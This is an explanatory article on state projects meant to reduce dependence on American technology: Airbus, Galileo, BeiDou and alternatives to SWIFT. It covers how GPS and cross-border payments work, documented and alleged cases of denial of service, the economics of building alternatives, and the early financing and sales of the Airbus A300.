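# Galileo, Airbus, BeiDou and other projects to end dependence on American technology

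## What the projects are and what they set out to replace

Since the late 1960s, governments in Europe, China and Russia have funded their own airliners, satellite navigation systems and payment networks, although foreign versions were already on sale or, in the case of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), free. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is the best known of these projects. Galileo is the European Union's counterpart to GPS, and BeiDou is China's. Russia and China have also set up systems for payments between banks, to rely less on SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that most banks use for payments abroad.

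Each of these projects began with a state whose airlines, armed forces or banks relied on a technology that another state or its firms controlled. Such reliance usually begins because the foreign product is better or cheaper than anything at home, and it may remain a good bargain for decades. But the leader, meaning the state whose government or firms supply the dominant version, can in principle withhold the product, degrade it or attach conditions to it, leaving the customer without an alternative. Before the first Galileo launches, the European Space Agency (ESA) pointed out in *Why Europe needs Galileo* that the military operators of the American and Russian navigation systems "give no guarantee to maintain an uninterrupted service".

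Technological counterbalancing means building or backing a home-grown alternative to a technology that a stronger state dominates, in order to depend less on that state. This aim separates it from ordinary industrial policy. Governments subsidise shipyards and car plants for jobs, exports or votes, and a critic can fairly ask whether the money earned a return. A counterbalancing project, like insurance, may be worth having even at a loss, so its accounts alone don't show whether it was a mistake.

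Closing the home market is also different from building an alternative. A tariff or ban pushes domestic buyers towards domestic sellers, and if those sellers have nothing adequate to offer, the buyers end up worse supplied. A government can build an alternative without closing the market. Europeans remain free to use GPS, and ESA planned from the start for one receiver to combine signals from Galileo, GPS and GLONASS, the Russian system.

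The motives for these projects are mixed. ESA called independence the chief reason for Galileo and listed new business for European equipment makers among the subsidiary ones. It also compared the decision to earlier ones on Airbus and the Ariane rocket, as did Constantine (2008), a US Air Force officer, in *GPS and Galileo*. According to *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023), China developed its system mainly for military purposes and then promoted it abroad for civilian ones.

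Airbus is the hardest case to classify. In April 1965 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, offered the French president, Charles de Gaulle, cooperation on aircraft as a way to reduce dependence on the United States. *Technological Non-Co-operation* (Lynch and Johnman, 2006) shows from the archives that Wilson also hoped British technology would help Britain join the European Economic Community, and that his ministers wanted to save an aircraft industry they thought could not survive alone. In January 1967 de Gaulle told Wilson that technical cooperation did not require British membership. With the main political reason for the project gone, the British government judged the aircraft on its commercial prospects, which officials thought poor, and withdrew in 1969. France and West Germany carried on. They may have valued independence more, but they were also more optimistic about the growth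 of air travel.

Scholars of international relations use several terms for resisting a stronger state. Hard balancing means countering it with arms or military alliances, as in Paul (2005), *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*. Soft balancing uses institutions, economic measures and diplomacy, which Pape (2005), *Soft Balancing against the United States*, describes as ways to delay and frustrate the stronger state's policies without challenging its military lead. Leash-slipping, a term from Layne (2006), *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, means building capabilities to act independently of a stronger state without expecting it to attack. Layne meant military capabilities, so an airliner fits the term loosely at best, and scholars dispute whether such projects count as balancing at all.

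### Satellite navigation

A navigation satellite carries a very accurate clock and broadcasts a signal that gives the satellite's position and the time of sending. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. The distance from a second satellite narrows this to the circle where the two spheres cross. A third satellite leaves two points, one of which can usually be ruled out because it is far out in space.

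Three satellites would therefore do if the receiver's own clock were perfect. It never is. An error of one millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres, and an atomic clock, as ESA's *How existing satellite navigation systems work* notes, is too heavy and expensive to put in each receiver. The way out is to treat the clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*, at known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the receiver has an equation:

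measured distance = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. Solving for the four unknowns x, y, z and b takes four equations, so the receiver needs signals from four satellites. Finding b also gives the receiver the precise time, which is why banks, telephone networks and electricity grids use the signals too.

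The US Space Force runs GPS. The first satellite was launched in 1978, and the system reached global coverage in 1993 with 24 satellites. Ground stations track the satellites and correct the data they broadcast, so control of the stations gives control of the service. GPS has a restricted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everyone else, which the United States deliberately made less accurate until 2000. The US standards institute NIST, cited by Sewall and colleagues, estimated that GPS brought the US economy about $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017, and that losing it could cost up to $1 billion a day.

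GPS receivers send nothing back to the system, and their users pay no fee and need no account. Adding a second system to a receiver does not make GPS work any less well. A multi-constellation receiver, which uses several systems at once, is more accurate because it has more satellites in view, and it can still use the others if one fails. Galileo and BeiDou could therefore gain users without persuading anyone to give up GPS, an advantage few challengers in other industries have had.

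### Large airliners

An airliner maker spends billions before it delivers any aircraft, then loses money on the first ones it sells. These take far more labour than later ones because workers get faster with practice. Economists call the resulting fall in unit cost the learning curve. An airline will not pay what a newcomer's tenth aircraft costs to build when an established firm can offer its five-hundredth, so the newcomer has to sell below cost for years and hope to survive until its own costs fall. The economist Benkard modelled this competition and could not explain firms' pricing without the learning curve. Using Lockheed's annual reports, he estimated its development costs at $2.5 billion.

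In 1966 the European manufacturers forecast a world market of 460 to 660 aircraft of the size planned for Airbus, over half of it in the United States. Airbus had to sell 300 to break even, and British officials did not believe it could. Even on the manufacturers' own forecast, two makers at most could have covered their costs, and a European one would have needed either American customers or nearly all the customers elsewhere.

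The number of main manufacturers of large airliners outside the communist countries fell from 22 at the end of the Second World War to 5 some decades later, according to a National Academies study. Most of the survivors' output was American. Lynch and Johnman give the United States 82 per cent of the non-communist world's aerospace output in the mid-1960s, against 7.4 per cent for Britain and 3.7 per cent for France. For large passenger aircraft alone, American Compass, in *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, estimates that Boeing built 60 per cent of those delivered worldwide in 1970, Douglas 26 per cent and all the European firms together 13 per cent. American Compass is a think tank that favours industrial policy and presents Airbus as a success, but its market shares broadly agree with the historians' account.

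An airline's dependence on a foreign aircraft maker differs from a ship's dependence on GPS because the airline owns its aircraft, which will still fly tomorrow if relations worsen. But it needs the maker for new aircraft, and for spare parts and technical support in the decades between orders.

### Cross-border payments

An international payment requires messaging, in which banks exchange payment instructions, and settlement, which moves the money between their accounts. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, handles only the messaging.

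Suppose that an importer in Istanbul owes a supplier in São Paulo $100,000. The two companies' banks have no accounts with each other, but each has a dollar account at some bank in New York, known as its correspondent. The payment then runs roughly as follows:

1. The Istanbul bank takes the money from the importer and sends its New York correspondent a SWIFT message with instructions to pay.
2. The correspondent checks the parties against its legal obligations, sanctions lists included, and deducts $100,000 from the Istanbul bank's account.
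3. It transfers the sum to the Brazilian bank's correspondent, for example over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own system, which both carries the message and settles the payment.
4. The second correspondent credits the Brazilian bank's account and notifies it by SWIFT, and the Brazilian bank pays the supplier.

When an importer pays in dollars, the money stays in the United States and only messages cross a border. The importer depends on both a messaging network in Belgium and two accounts governed by American law.

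A group of 239 banks in 15 countries founded SWIFT in 1973 to replace telex, which required staff to verify payment messages by hand. *International Financial Messaging Systems* (Wong and Nelson, 2021), a study for the US Congress, reports that SWIFT carried 8.4 billion messages in 2019 and linked more than 11,500 institutions in some 200 countries by the end of 2020. Banks join because the banks they deal with have already joined. This network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it, hinders rival networks, which are of little use to their first members however well they work.

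Formally, SWIFT is not under American control. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by about 2,400 financial institutions, and the National Bank of Belgium leads its oversight together with other central banks, including the Federal Reserve. SWIFT says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and must follow EU regulations. Those regulations required most of its disconnections, including those of Iranian banks in 2012 and of Russian banks from 2022 onwards.

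In November 2018 SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks, although European governments still supported the nuclear agreement with Iran that the United States had left that year. SWIFT's own explanation cites the stability of the global financial system and does not mention the United States. Wong and Nelson add that a 2012 law allowed the American president to impose sanctions on messaging providers that served designated Iranian banks, so SWIFT would have risked sanctions by keeping those banks connected. Sanctions on third-country firms that deal with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions. They work on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, because its owners are banks, and hardly any large international bank can do without dollar accounts in New York. In 2019 the dollar made up about 40 per cent of SWIFT payment messages by value, ahead of the euro at about 35 per cent.

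American pressure on SWIFT comes from the settlement of payments rather than the messages about them. If a country builds its own messaging network, its banks can still exchange messages with their partners when SWIFT shuts them out, but any payment in dollars has to pass through New York.

### The projects

The table lists the main attempts to replace these three technologies.

| Project | Sponsor | What it replaces | Start | First full service | Status in late 2026 |
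|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | France and West Germany; Britain until 1969 and again from 1979; Spain from 1971 | Boeing and Douglas airliners | 1967 | 1974 | In service; one of the two leading makers |
| C919 airliner | China | Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 | 2008 | 2023 | In service, chiefly with Chinese airlines |
| MC-21 airliner | Russia | Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 | 2000s | None by the end of 2025 | Years behind schedule |
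| GLONASS | Soviet Union, then Russia | GPS (built in parallel) | 1976 | 1995; restored in 2011 after a decline | In service |
| BeiDou | China | GPS | 1994 | 2020 (global) | In service |
| Galileo | European Union, with ESA | GPS | Idea from the early 1990s; approval in 2002 | 2016 (initial services) | In service |
| SPFS | Russia's central bank | SWIFT messaging | 2014 | 2014 | In service |
| CIPS | China's central bank | Settlement of renminbi payments through banks abroad; SWIFT messaging in part | 2012 | 2015 | In service |
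| INSTEX | France, Germany and Britain | Ordinary bank payments for trade with Iran | 2019 | Never; one transaction, in 2020 | Closed in 2023 |

The dates are less comparable than they look. Airbus carried its first paying passengers seven years after a government agreement, but it had only one model in service and did not make an operating profit until 1990. BeiDou took 26 years to cover the globe but served China and its neighbours well before that. The payment systems started quickly because the software is the easy part, and their launch dates don't indicate how many foreign banks joined.

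"Replace" overstates what some of these projects do. CIPS, the Chinese payment system, settles renminbi payments without routing them through New York, but in 2021 it still relied on SWIFT messages to reach most banks abroad. The C919, a Chinese airliner, competes with Airbus as much as with Boeing. Airbus was Europe's challenger to American manufacturers in the 1970s, but to Chinese planners it is now another foreign supplier.

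## How a supplier can cut off, degrade or watch a service

Denial is when the leader cuts off, degrades or restricts a service that others rely on. To do this, a government needs authority over whoever runs the service and a means of carrying it out, such as a command to its armed forces, a sanctions order or the refusal of an export licence. Whether denial is worthwhile depends on whom it affects, how soon, and what the supplier loses.

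| Service | Who controls it | What restricts it | Who loses the service | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS worldwide | US armed forces | A command to the satellites | Every civilian user, Americans included | Minutes |
| GPS in one area | Anyone with a strong enough transmitter | Jamming | Every user within range | At once, while the jamming lasts |
| SWIFT | A Belgian cooperative under EU law, whose owners need dollar accounts | An EU regulation or the threat of American sanctions | The banks named, and their customers | Days |
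| Card networks | Visa and Mastercard | An American sanctions order or the companies' own decision | Cardholders and shops in the area concerned | Days |
| Aircraft parts | Manufacturers and their governments | An export ban | Airlines that fly the aircraft | Months, as stocks run down |

GPS is poorly suited to cutting off or watching particular users. Its receivers send nothing back, so the operators cannot tell who is using the signal or exclude a single user. They can degrade the open signal for everyone. Someone with no control over the satellites can also jam the faint signal locally by transmitting a stronger one. Sewall and colleagues note that North Korea jammed GPS in South Korea several times between 2010 and 2016.

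Owning a satellite system doesn't protect a country from jamming. In March 2026 Al Jazeera carried a claim that Iran was guiding missiles with an "unjammable" version of BeiDou. The RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, consulted its advisers and rejected the claim in *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026). A home-grown system removes only the risk that a foreign owner will switch off or degrade the signal at its source.

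Access to SWIFT is much easier to cut off selectively. Every message identifies its sender and receiver, and the cooperative can disconnect one bank while leaving others connected.

### Exclusion and surveillance

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such points of control come about. Network effects leave a few hubs carrying most of the traffic. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency or market power, but the government of the country where a hub is located gains power over dealings between foreigners. Farrell and Newman call the use of this power weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

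A government that controls a chokepoint, a part of a network or supply chain that few can replace, can shut others out. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. The government can also leave everyone connected and read the traffic. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch all the inmates.

The United States was monitoring SWIFT well before the exclusions. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The arrangement stayed secret until the *New York Times* reported it in 2006. Some European politicians objected on civil liberties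 grounds, but according to Farrell and Newman the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved, provided the Americans shared what they found.

The theory sets conditions that most governments cannot meet. The network must have a hub, and the oil market has too many buyers and sellers to offer a single point of control. The government also needs legal or physical authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and has needed the agreement of all its members to act. The United States could read a great deal of foreign internet traffic, but it had few legal means of ordering its technology companies to cut other countries off, and it saw an advantage in keeping the network open.

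Of the three technologies the counterbalancing projects set out to replace, only payments fit this account well. GPS and airliners are closer to what Farrell and Newman treat as an older and simpler problem, in which a buyer depends on a seller and has no substitute. GPS also does not let the United States watch its users, but BeiDou has a two-way messaging function, which is one reason Sewall and colleagues warn that it could be used for surveillance.

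Governments and companies feared depending on hubs controlled by others long before the theory existed. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of international telegraph cables and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by developing wireless. SWIFT also began partly out of this fear. In the 1970s, First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so they built SWIFT, a cooperative that had itself become the chokepoint forty years later.

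### GPS: what happened and what is alleged

Until May 2000, a feature called Selective Availability made the open GPS signal less accurate by adding small, constantly changing errors to the satellites' timing. The errors had to differ between satellites, because a receiver would have treated an error common to all of them as an error in its own clock, leaving the calculated position unaffected. The calculated position wandered by up to 100 metres and occasionally further, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Only the American military had full accuracy.

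The US government stopped blurring the signals from all satellites at once, a few minutes after midnight on 2 May, according to *Selective Availability* on its GPS website. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, promised civilians up to ten times better accuracy. He cited transport safety, science and commerce, and said that, according to threat assessments, the change would do minimal harm to national security. Some people in the industry gave Aviation Today other explanations, including that the decision would help Vice President Al Gore's presidential bid.

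Clinton left open the option of denying GPS to particular regions. In the White House text of his statement, he said the United States had demonstrated that it could do so when its security was threatened. Lopez reported for *FlightGlobal* that the Pentagon also kept permission to bring back the blurring in a particular region. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the blurring feature, which an archived version of *Selective Availability* describes as making the policy of 2000 permanent. Leaving the feature out gives foreign governments more assurance than a promise not to use it, but the United States could still deny GPS by region.

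Accounts of why China built BeiDou often begin with the container ship *Yinhe*. In the summer of 1993 American intelligence reported that it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. According to Richards (1993), *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship*, the US Navy shadowed the ship and kept it out of the Gulf, and the United Arab Emirates, under American pressure, refused it a berth in Dubai. Saudi officials eventually led an inspection of its 600 containers. The State Department admitted that the inspection found none of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. A former State Department analyst recalled in ADST's oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018) that the suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. China demanded an apology and $13 million, but the State Department only called the affair "unfortunate", according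 to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*.

The intelligence may have been outdated rather than invented. Di Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme, told the Stanford University News Service that the chemicals had been on the original loading list until Chinese customs prohibited their export.

Chinese accounts also allege that the Americans jammed the ship's GPS so that it could not navigate. Jamming was technically possible because the warships were close by, though switching off the satellites for a single ship was not. The warships and closed ports were enough to keep the *Yinhe* at sea for weeks even if its GPS worked.

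The evidence that America interfered with GPS during the 1996 Taiwan crisis, when China fired three missiles into the sea near the island, is weaker still. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* quotes an unnamed retired Chinese officer, speaking thirteen years later, who said that the first missile had hit its target but that "we lost track of the second and the third". He blamed American interference with GPS.

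Later accounts differ on what GPS was doing. Goward (2023), in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, says it was guiding the missiles. The Diplomat's *The Economic and Military Impact of China's BeiDou Navigation System* says China was using it to track them, and asserts that the United States cut off the signal to the Pacific. The South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* mentions only "suggestions" of deliberate disruption. The officer's rank also varies, from colonel in The Diplomat to general in a note by Sewall and colleagues, who call the disruption "alleged". Most of these accounts repeat the same officer's words, so having several of them adds little to the evidence.

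Cutting off the signal across the Pacific would also have affected ships, aircraft and surveyors, but neither Goward nor The Diplomat cites anyone who noticed. Fewer people would have noticed jamming near the missiles' path, or an ordinary fault in the missiles or the Chinese tracking equipment.

China had begun BeiDou two years before the episode, which can at most have sped up or enlarged the programme. The officers' belief that the Americans had interfered may be enough to explain Chinese decisions. But because the interference is unproved, the case should count for very little in estimating how often suppliers deny service.

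### Banks and cards

Regulations and company announcements document the payment cases. Nobody disputes that the cut-offs happened, but there are doubts about the motives for them and their effects.

In 2010 some 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. On 30 January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to SWIFT demanding their removal. Three days later a Senate committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. By mid-March, about six weeks after the letter, the EU had banned messaging services for the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT had announced that it would disconnect them. Iran's foreign minister later made the return to SWIFT a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual deal included it, which suggests that exclusion hurt Iran. It is hard to say how much of the harm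 came from losing SWIFT, because Iran was under oil and banking sanctions at the same time.

Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled against united European opposition. In November 2018, however, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks against the EU's wishes. Farrell and Newman attribute this to the threat of American sanctions, which is a strong inference about SWIFT's motive.

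After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians discussed removing its banks from SWIFT. Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, warned that its reaction would be "without limits". The banks kept their connections that time, but Russia responded to the threat by starting work on its own messaging system.

In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for several Russian banks after the United States imposed sanctions on the banks or their owners. That December, an American order prohibited US companies from supplying services to Crimea. As American firms, both had to comply, and they stopped serving cards there within days. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they suspended business in the whole of Russia, although no order required them to. Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. Russians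 could still use their Visa and Mastercard cards at home, because after 2014 the country had moved domestic card payments onto its own processing system.

The same month, the EU gave SWIFT ten days to disconnect seven Russian banks. The EU did not have Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, disconnected until June. Gazprombank, which European companies used to pay for Russian gas, stayed connected after that.

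### When an alternative is worth its cost

A government deciding whether to build an alternative faces much the same problem as a householder buying insurance. It should build if

p × L + B > C

Here *p* is the chance of denial in a given year, and *L* is the loss that denial would cause. *B* is the value of other yearly benefits, such as exports or a more accurate service, and *C* is the yearly cost, including a share of construction costs.

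Suppose denial would cost a country €20 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is €1 billion a year. If an alternative would prevent that loss and bring €0.3 billion a year in other benefits, its total benefit would be €1.3 billion a year, so it would be worth building at €1.1 billion a year.

That calculation assumes that the alternative prevents the entire loss, and few alternatives do. Suppose it leaves €8 billion of the €20 billion uncovered. The country still expects to lose 5 per cent of €8 billion, or €0.4 billion a year, so the alternative saves only €0.6 billion. Adding the other benefits brings the total to €0.9 billion, which no longer covers the project's cost.

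But an alternative may also make denial less likely, because a leader gains less by cutting off a customer who can partly manage without it. If *q* is the new chance of denial and *R* the loss that remains, the condition becomes

p × L − q × R + B > C

If deterrence cuts the chance of denial from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the remaining expected loss drops to €0.08 billion, the total benefit rises to €1.22 billion, and the project is again worth its cost. Deterrence adds to the benefit only because the alternative would not prevent the whole loss. If it did, *R* would be zero and a lower chance of denial would save nothing further. A project that works by deterrence is also hard to defend afterwards, because the event that would have justified it never happens.

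There are few real figures for the loss. Gleason (2009), in *Galileo*, cites a Dutch estimate that a two-day failure of GPS would cost European transport €220 million. At that daily rate, a month's outage would cost €3.3 billion, so preventing such outages would justify spending €1 billion a year only if one would otherwise happen about every three years. This calculation leaves out banks, telephone networks and electricity grids, but it also assumes that airlines and hauliers would not adapt over the month, which they presumably would. Still, a European case for an alternative to GPS has to rest on large losses outside transport or large benefits of other kinds.

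The chance that a supplier will deny service is harder to estimate than the loss this would cause, and the chance differs greatly between countries. None of the GPS episodes is a documented case of the United States withdrawing the signal from an ally. China, however, has to plan for a war over Taiwan, in which American forces would have strong reason to deny it GPS when losing it would do the most damage. An average over peaceful years is of little use in estimating that risk.

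### The cost to the leader

Denying a service drives customers away and makes the rest distrust the supplier, so one might expect leaders to do it very rarely. Clinton ended the blurring of GPS partly for commercial reasons. According to Farrell and Newman, the Chinese government seems to have reconsidered its whole reliance on foreign chips after the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its American suppliers. They also quote Vladimir Putin, who said of sanctions in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

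The expected damage has not stopped suppliers from cutting off service. Visa and Mastercard each earned about 4 per cent of their 2021 revenue from business connected with Russia, and both suspended it within two weeks of the invasion. When a government orders the cutoff, as over Crimea, the company that loses the customers has no say. The political damage comes slowly. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying, so a leading state can use its position many times before losing it.

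They think allies pose the greatest danger to American control, because allies depend on these networks more than China or Russia do and are better able to build their own. That ought to make the United States careful with Europe, but in 2018 it threatened European companies with penalties for trade with Iran that their own governments wanted to continue.

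## How Airbus was financed and won its first customers

Once governments decide that an alternative is worth its cost, they have to support it until customers want it. For Airbus, this took about twenty years, from the consortium's founding in 1970 to its first operating profit.

### Why a new airliner maker loses money

Much of the early loss comes from the learning curve. If the first aircraft costs C(1) to build, the *n*th costs

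C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where *b* measures how quickly costs fall. According to Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, the industry agrees that they fall by 20 per cent each time output doubles. So 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the first aircraft costs $100 million, the second costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million and the eighth about $51 million.

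If each doubling of total output cuts the cost of building an aircraft by 20%, a newcomer building its 50th aircraft is four doublings behind an established firm building its 800th of a similar type. The newcomer's aircraft therefore costs about 2.4 times as much to build (1 ÷ 0.8⁴), even if its workers and machines are just as good.

Around 1990 a Boeing 737 sold for $25 million to $30 million, by Klepper's figures. If the established firm charges $25 million and spends $20 million on its 800th aircraft, the newcomer spends about $49 million on its 50th but can charge only $25 million for it. The newcomer's cost per aircraft doesn't fall to $25 million until the 400th. By then it has lost about $4.6 billion, and it must sell about 1,300 aircraft to break even.

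Airbus sold only 481 of its first model, the A300, between 1974 and 1998, according to *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001). The A300's rivals, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and Lockheed TriStar, were only a few years older. But when the smaller A320 appeared in 1988, Boeing had been building the competing 737 for about two decades.

A firm with several models has a further advantage, because some of what its workers learn on one model helps with the next. Airbus officials blamed the A300's high cost on the lack of such experience. In a simulation by Baldwin and Krugman, which Klepper discusses, that cost was about 17 per cent above Boeing's at the same scale of production.

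Development costs come on top of this. In 1967 the governments expected the A300 project to cost $532 million, American Compass reports. That is $1.8 million per aircraft if spread over 300 aircraft, but more than $10 million if spread over 50. Klepper attributes about 90 per cent of the industry's economies of scale to learning, so development is the smaller part of a newcomer's cost disadvantage. But the newcomer has to pay for it first, five or six years before the first delivery and with no proof that anyone will buy.

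### Launch aid

After several commercial failures, European manufacturers would not take this risk alone, and Klepper thinks they could not have raised the money without state support. Their governments provided launch aid, which is a loan for developing a new aircraft. According to American Compass, these loans had interest rates lower than commercial rates and were repaid through a royalty on sales.

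Repaying a loan through royalties moves much of the risk from the maker to the lender. Suppose a government lends $1 billion and takes $2.5 million from each aircraft sold. It gets its money back, without interest, at the 400th sale. If the company sells only 150, the government receives $375 million and loses the other $625 million. A bank that had made an ordinary loan would still demand that $625 million, which might bankrupt the company.

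The governments first agreed that France and Britain would each finance 37.5 per cent of the A300 and West Germany 25 per cent. After Britain left, France and West Germany took half each. Private lenders carried little of the risk on this first model. In 1992 the European Community and the United States agreed to limit government support and capped direct government loans at about a third of a new model's development cost.

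Sales of the A300 fell short, and the governments responded by lending more. Airlines prefer to buy several sizes of aircraft from one maker, so Airbus could not survive on a single model. Klepper says that neither the A300 nor its successor, the A310, had come close to breaking even when the governments committed to further models. They had decided in the 1960s to subsidise one aircraft and were now subsidising a whole range. Klepper puts total support from 1970 to about 1990 at $11 billion to $12 billion or more, and American Compass puts launch aid alone at more than $22 billion up to 2018. Europe and the United States fought a long trade dispute over the subsidies.

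Public money also affected the competition before anyone had sold an aircraft. An established firm can sometimes drive out a newcomer by cutting prices until the newcomer runs out of cash, but this is pointless if governments have shown that they will keep providing money. In Klepper's model, launch aid only convinces the established firm that the newcomer will stay. It does not change how many aircraft either firm decides to build.

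The German government provided a different kind of subsidy in 1989, when the carmaker Daimler-Benz took over the German partner in Airbus. Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, but German workers earned marks. An aircraft sold for $30 million brought in 54 million marks at an exchange rate of 1.80 and only 45 million at 1.50, while wages stayed the same. Daimler-Benz would not take on the business without protection against a weaker dollar, so the government promised to compensate it when the dollar was worth less than 1.80 marks. Klepper expected the bill for 1990 to be about 240 million marks. The guarantee paid more the more aircraft the company built, whereas launch aid helps a company to start building an aircraft.

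### The partners and their work

Britain, France and West Germany signed their first agreement on 26 September 1967. Each country's share of the work matched its share of the costs. The French firm Sud Aviation was to lead the airframe design and Britain's Rolls-Royce was to supply the engines, an exchange that Kingsley-Jones describes as an offset. The governments would launch the A300 only if Air France, Lufthansa and British European Airways together agreed to buy at least 75, according to FlightGlobal.

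The arrangement over engines soon collapsed. Rolls-Royce was putting its effort into the RB211, an engine for Lockheed's TriStar, and work on the more powerful engine for the A300 nearly stopped. European airlines were also revising their passenger forecasts, and a 300-seat aircraft began to look too big. Roger Béteille, the engineer in charge of the design, worked in secret with a small team on a version for up to 250 passengers. It could use any of three less powerful engines that were already available, two of them American. Airbus' *Trouble and strife*, part of the company's history of itself, says the new engine had accounted for a large part of the development cost. The redesign made the aircraft cheaper and easier to sell, but it also removed much of the benefit Britain had expected from the project.

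Britain formally withdrew from the Airbus project in April 1969. It doubted the market for the aircraft and was also short of money. *Perfidious Albion?*, a study of the decision, describes the currency crisis of 1967 and an official inquiry that concluded the aircraft industry already received too much public support.

The French government was wavering too, because it was also paying for Concorde and another airliner, the Mercure. Henri Ziegler, a leading figure in the project and former head of Air France, told the transport minister that stopping Airbus would put 30,000 people out of work, most of them French. West Germany, which saw a chance to rebuild an aircraft industry destroyed by the war, offered to pay up to half the cost if France did the same. The two governments signed an agreement on 29 May 1969, according to IRSEM (2025), a French defence research institute. Arguments about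 jobs and industry, more than dependence on America, saved the project when it came closest to ending.

Hawker Siddeley, the British firm designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor and invested £35 million of its own money. The German government lent it another £35 million, in effect paying to keep British wings on the aircraft.

In December 1970 the French and German partners created Airbus Industrie with equal shares. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run a joint business while remaining separate. Spain's CASA joined in 1971. The French made the cockpit, the control systems and the lower centre of the fuselage, and the Germans made most of the rest of the fuselage. The wings came from Britain, their moving parts from the Netherlands and the horizontal tail from Spain. Final assembly took place at Sud Aviation's site in Toulouse.

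Felix Kracht, who organised production, insisted on doing each job only once, in one place. If two countries had each built half the wings, each factory would always have made half as many as a single factory building them all, and the learning curve implies that its wings would have cost 25 per cent more. Britain and France had accepted duplication on Concorde, with an assembly line in each country. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Contender* sums up Airbus's management approach as doing the opposite of Concorde. The factories sent sections to Toulouse with the wiring, pipes and insulation already installed, and a small headquarters there made day-to-day decisions without asking the partners.

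Britain returned to Airbus in January 1979, when British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, took 20 per cent of the consortium. France and West Germany kept 37.9 per cent each, and CASA held the rest. Airbus' *Technology leaders* reports that the British government lent about £50 million towards the A310, on conditions that included a British order for Airbus aircraft. Sir Freddie Laker had met that condition in late 1978 by ordering ten A300s.

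The consortium became a single company in the 2000s, after mergers had reduced the number of aircraft makers on both sides of the Atlantic. Airbus now has ordinary shareholders, though the French, German and Spanish governments held about 26 per cent of the shares in 2023, according to American Compass.

### Finding buyers for the A300

The A300 was the first wide-body (two-aisle) airliner with only two engines. The DC-10 and the TriStar had three, which many in the industry still considered the safe minimum for long distances. On busy short and medium routes, a third engine added to the price, the maintenance and the fuel bill. Airbus claimed that an A300 cost 20 per cent less to operate per trip, and the rise in oil prices from 1973 made that saving more attractive.

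Airlines still hesitated. Their spare parts, maintenance and training suited American aircraft, and fierce competition between Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had made those companies' larger aircraft cheap enough to tempt airlines on shorter routes. The first orders were small. Lufthansa took three A300s, far fewer than its share of the 75 that the governments had once demanded. In September 1974, Korean Airlines became the first customer outside Europe when it ordered four. Indian Airlines, South African Airways and the French domestic airline Air Inter ordered three or four each.

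From December 1975, sales stopped almost completely for 18 months. Airbus' *Champagne and drought* describes unsold aircraft collecting in Toulouse and production falling to one every two months. At six aircraft a year, going from the 30th to the 60th takes five years, so the company was barely moving down the learning curve. Some people wanted to stop production, but Béteille and his colleagues refused because they believed this would finish Airbus. They were probably right, since the workers would have left and taken their experience with them.

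Thai Airways ended a long period without orders when it ordered two A300s in May 1977. The same month, Airbus announced an arrangement with Eastern Air Lines, one of the four largest American airlines. Eastern would take four A300s for six months and could return them if it decided not to buy. By the usual account, Eastern paid one dollar, and the head of the American aviation regulator described the lease as "essentially for free".

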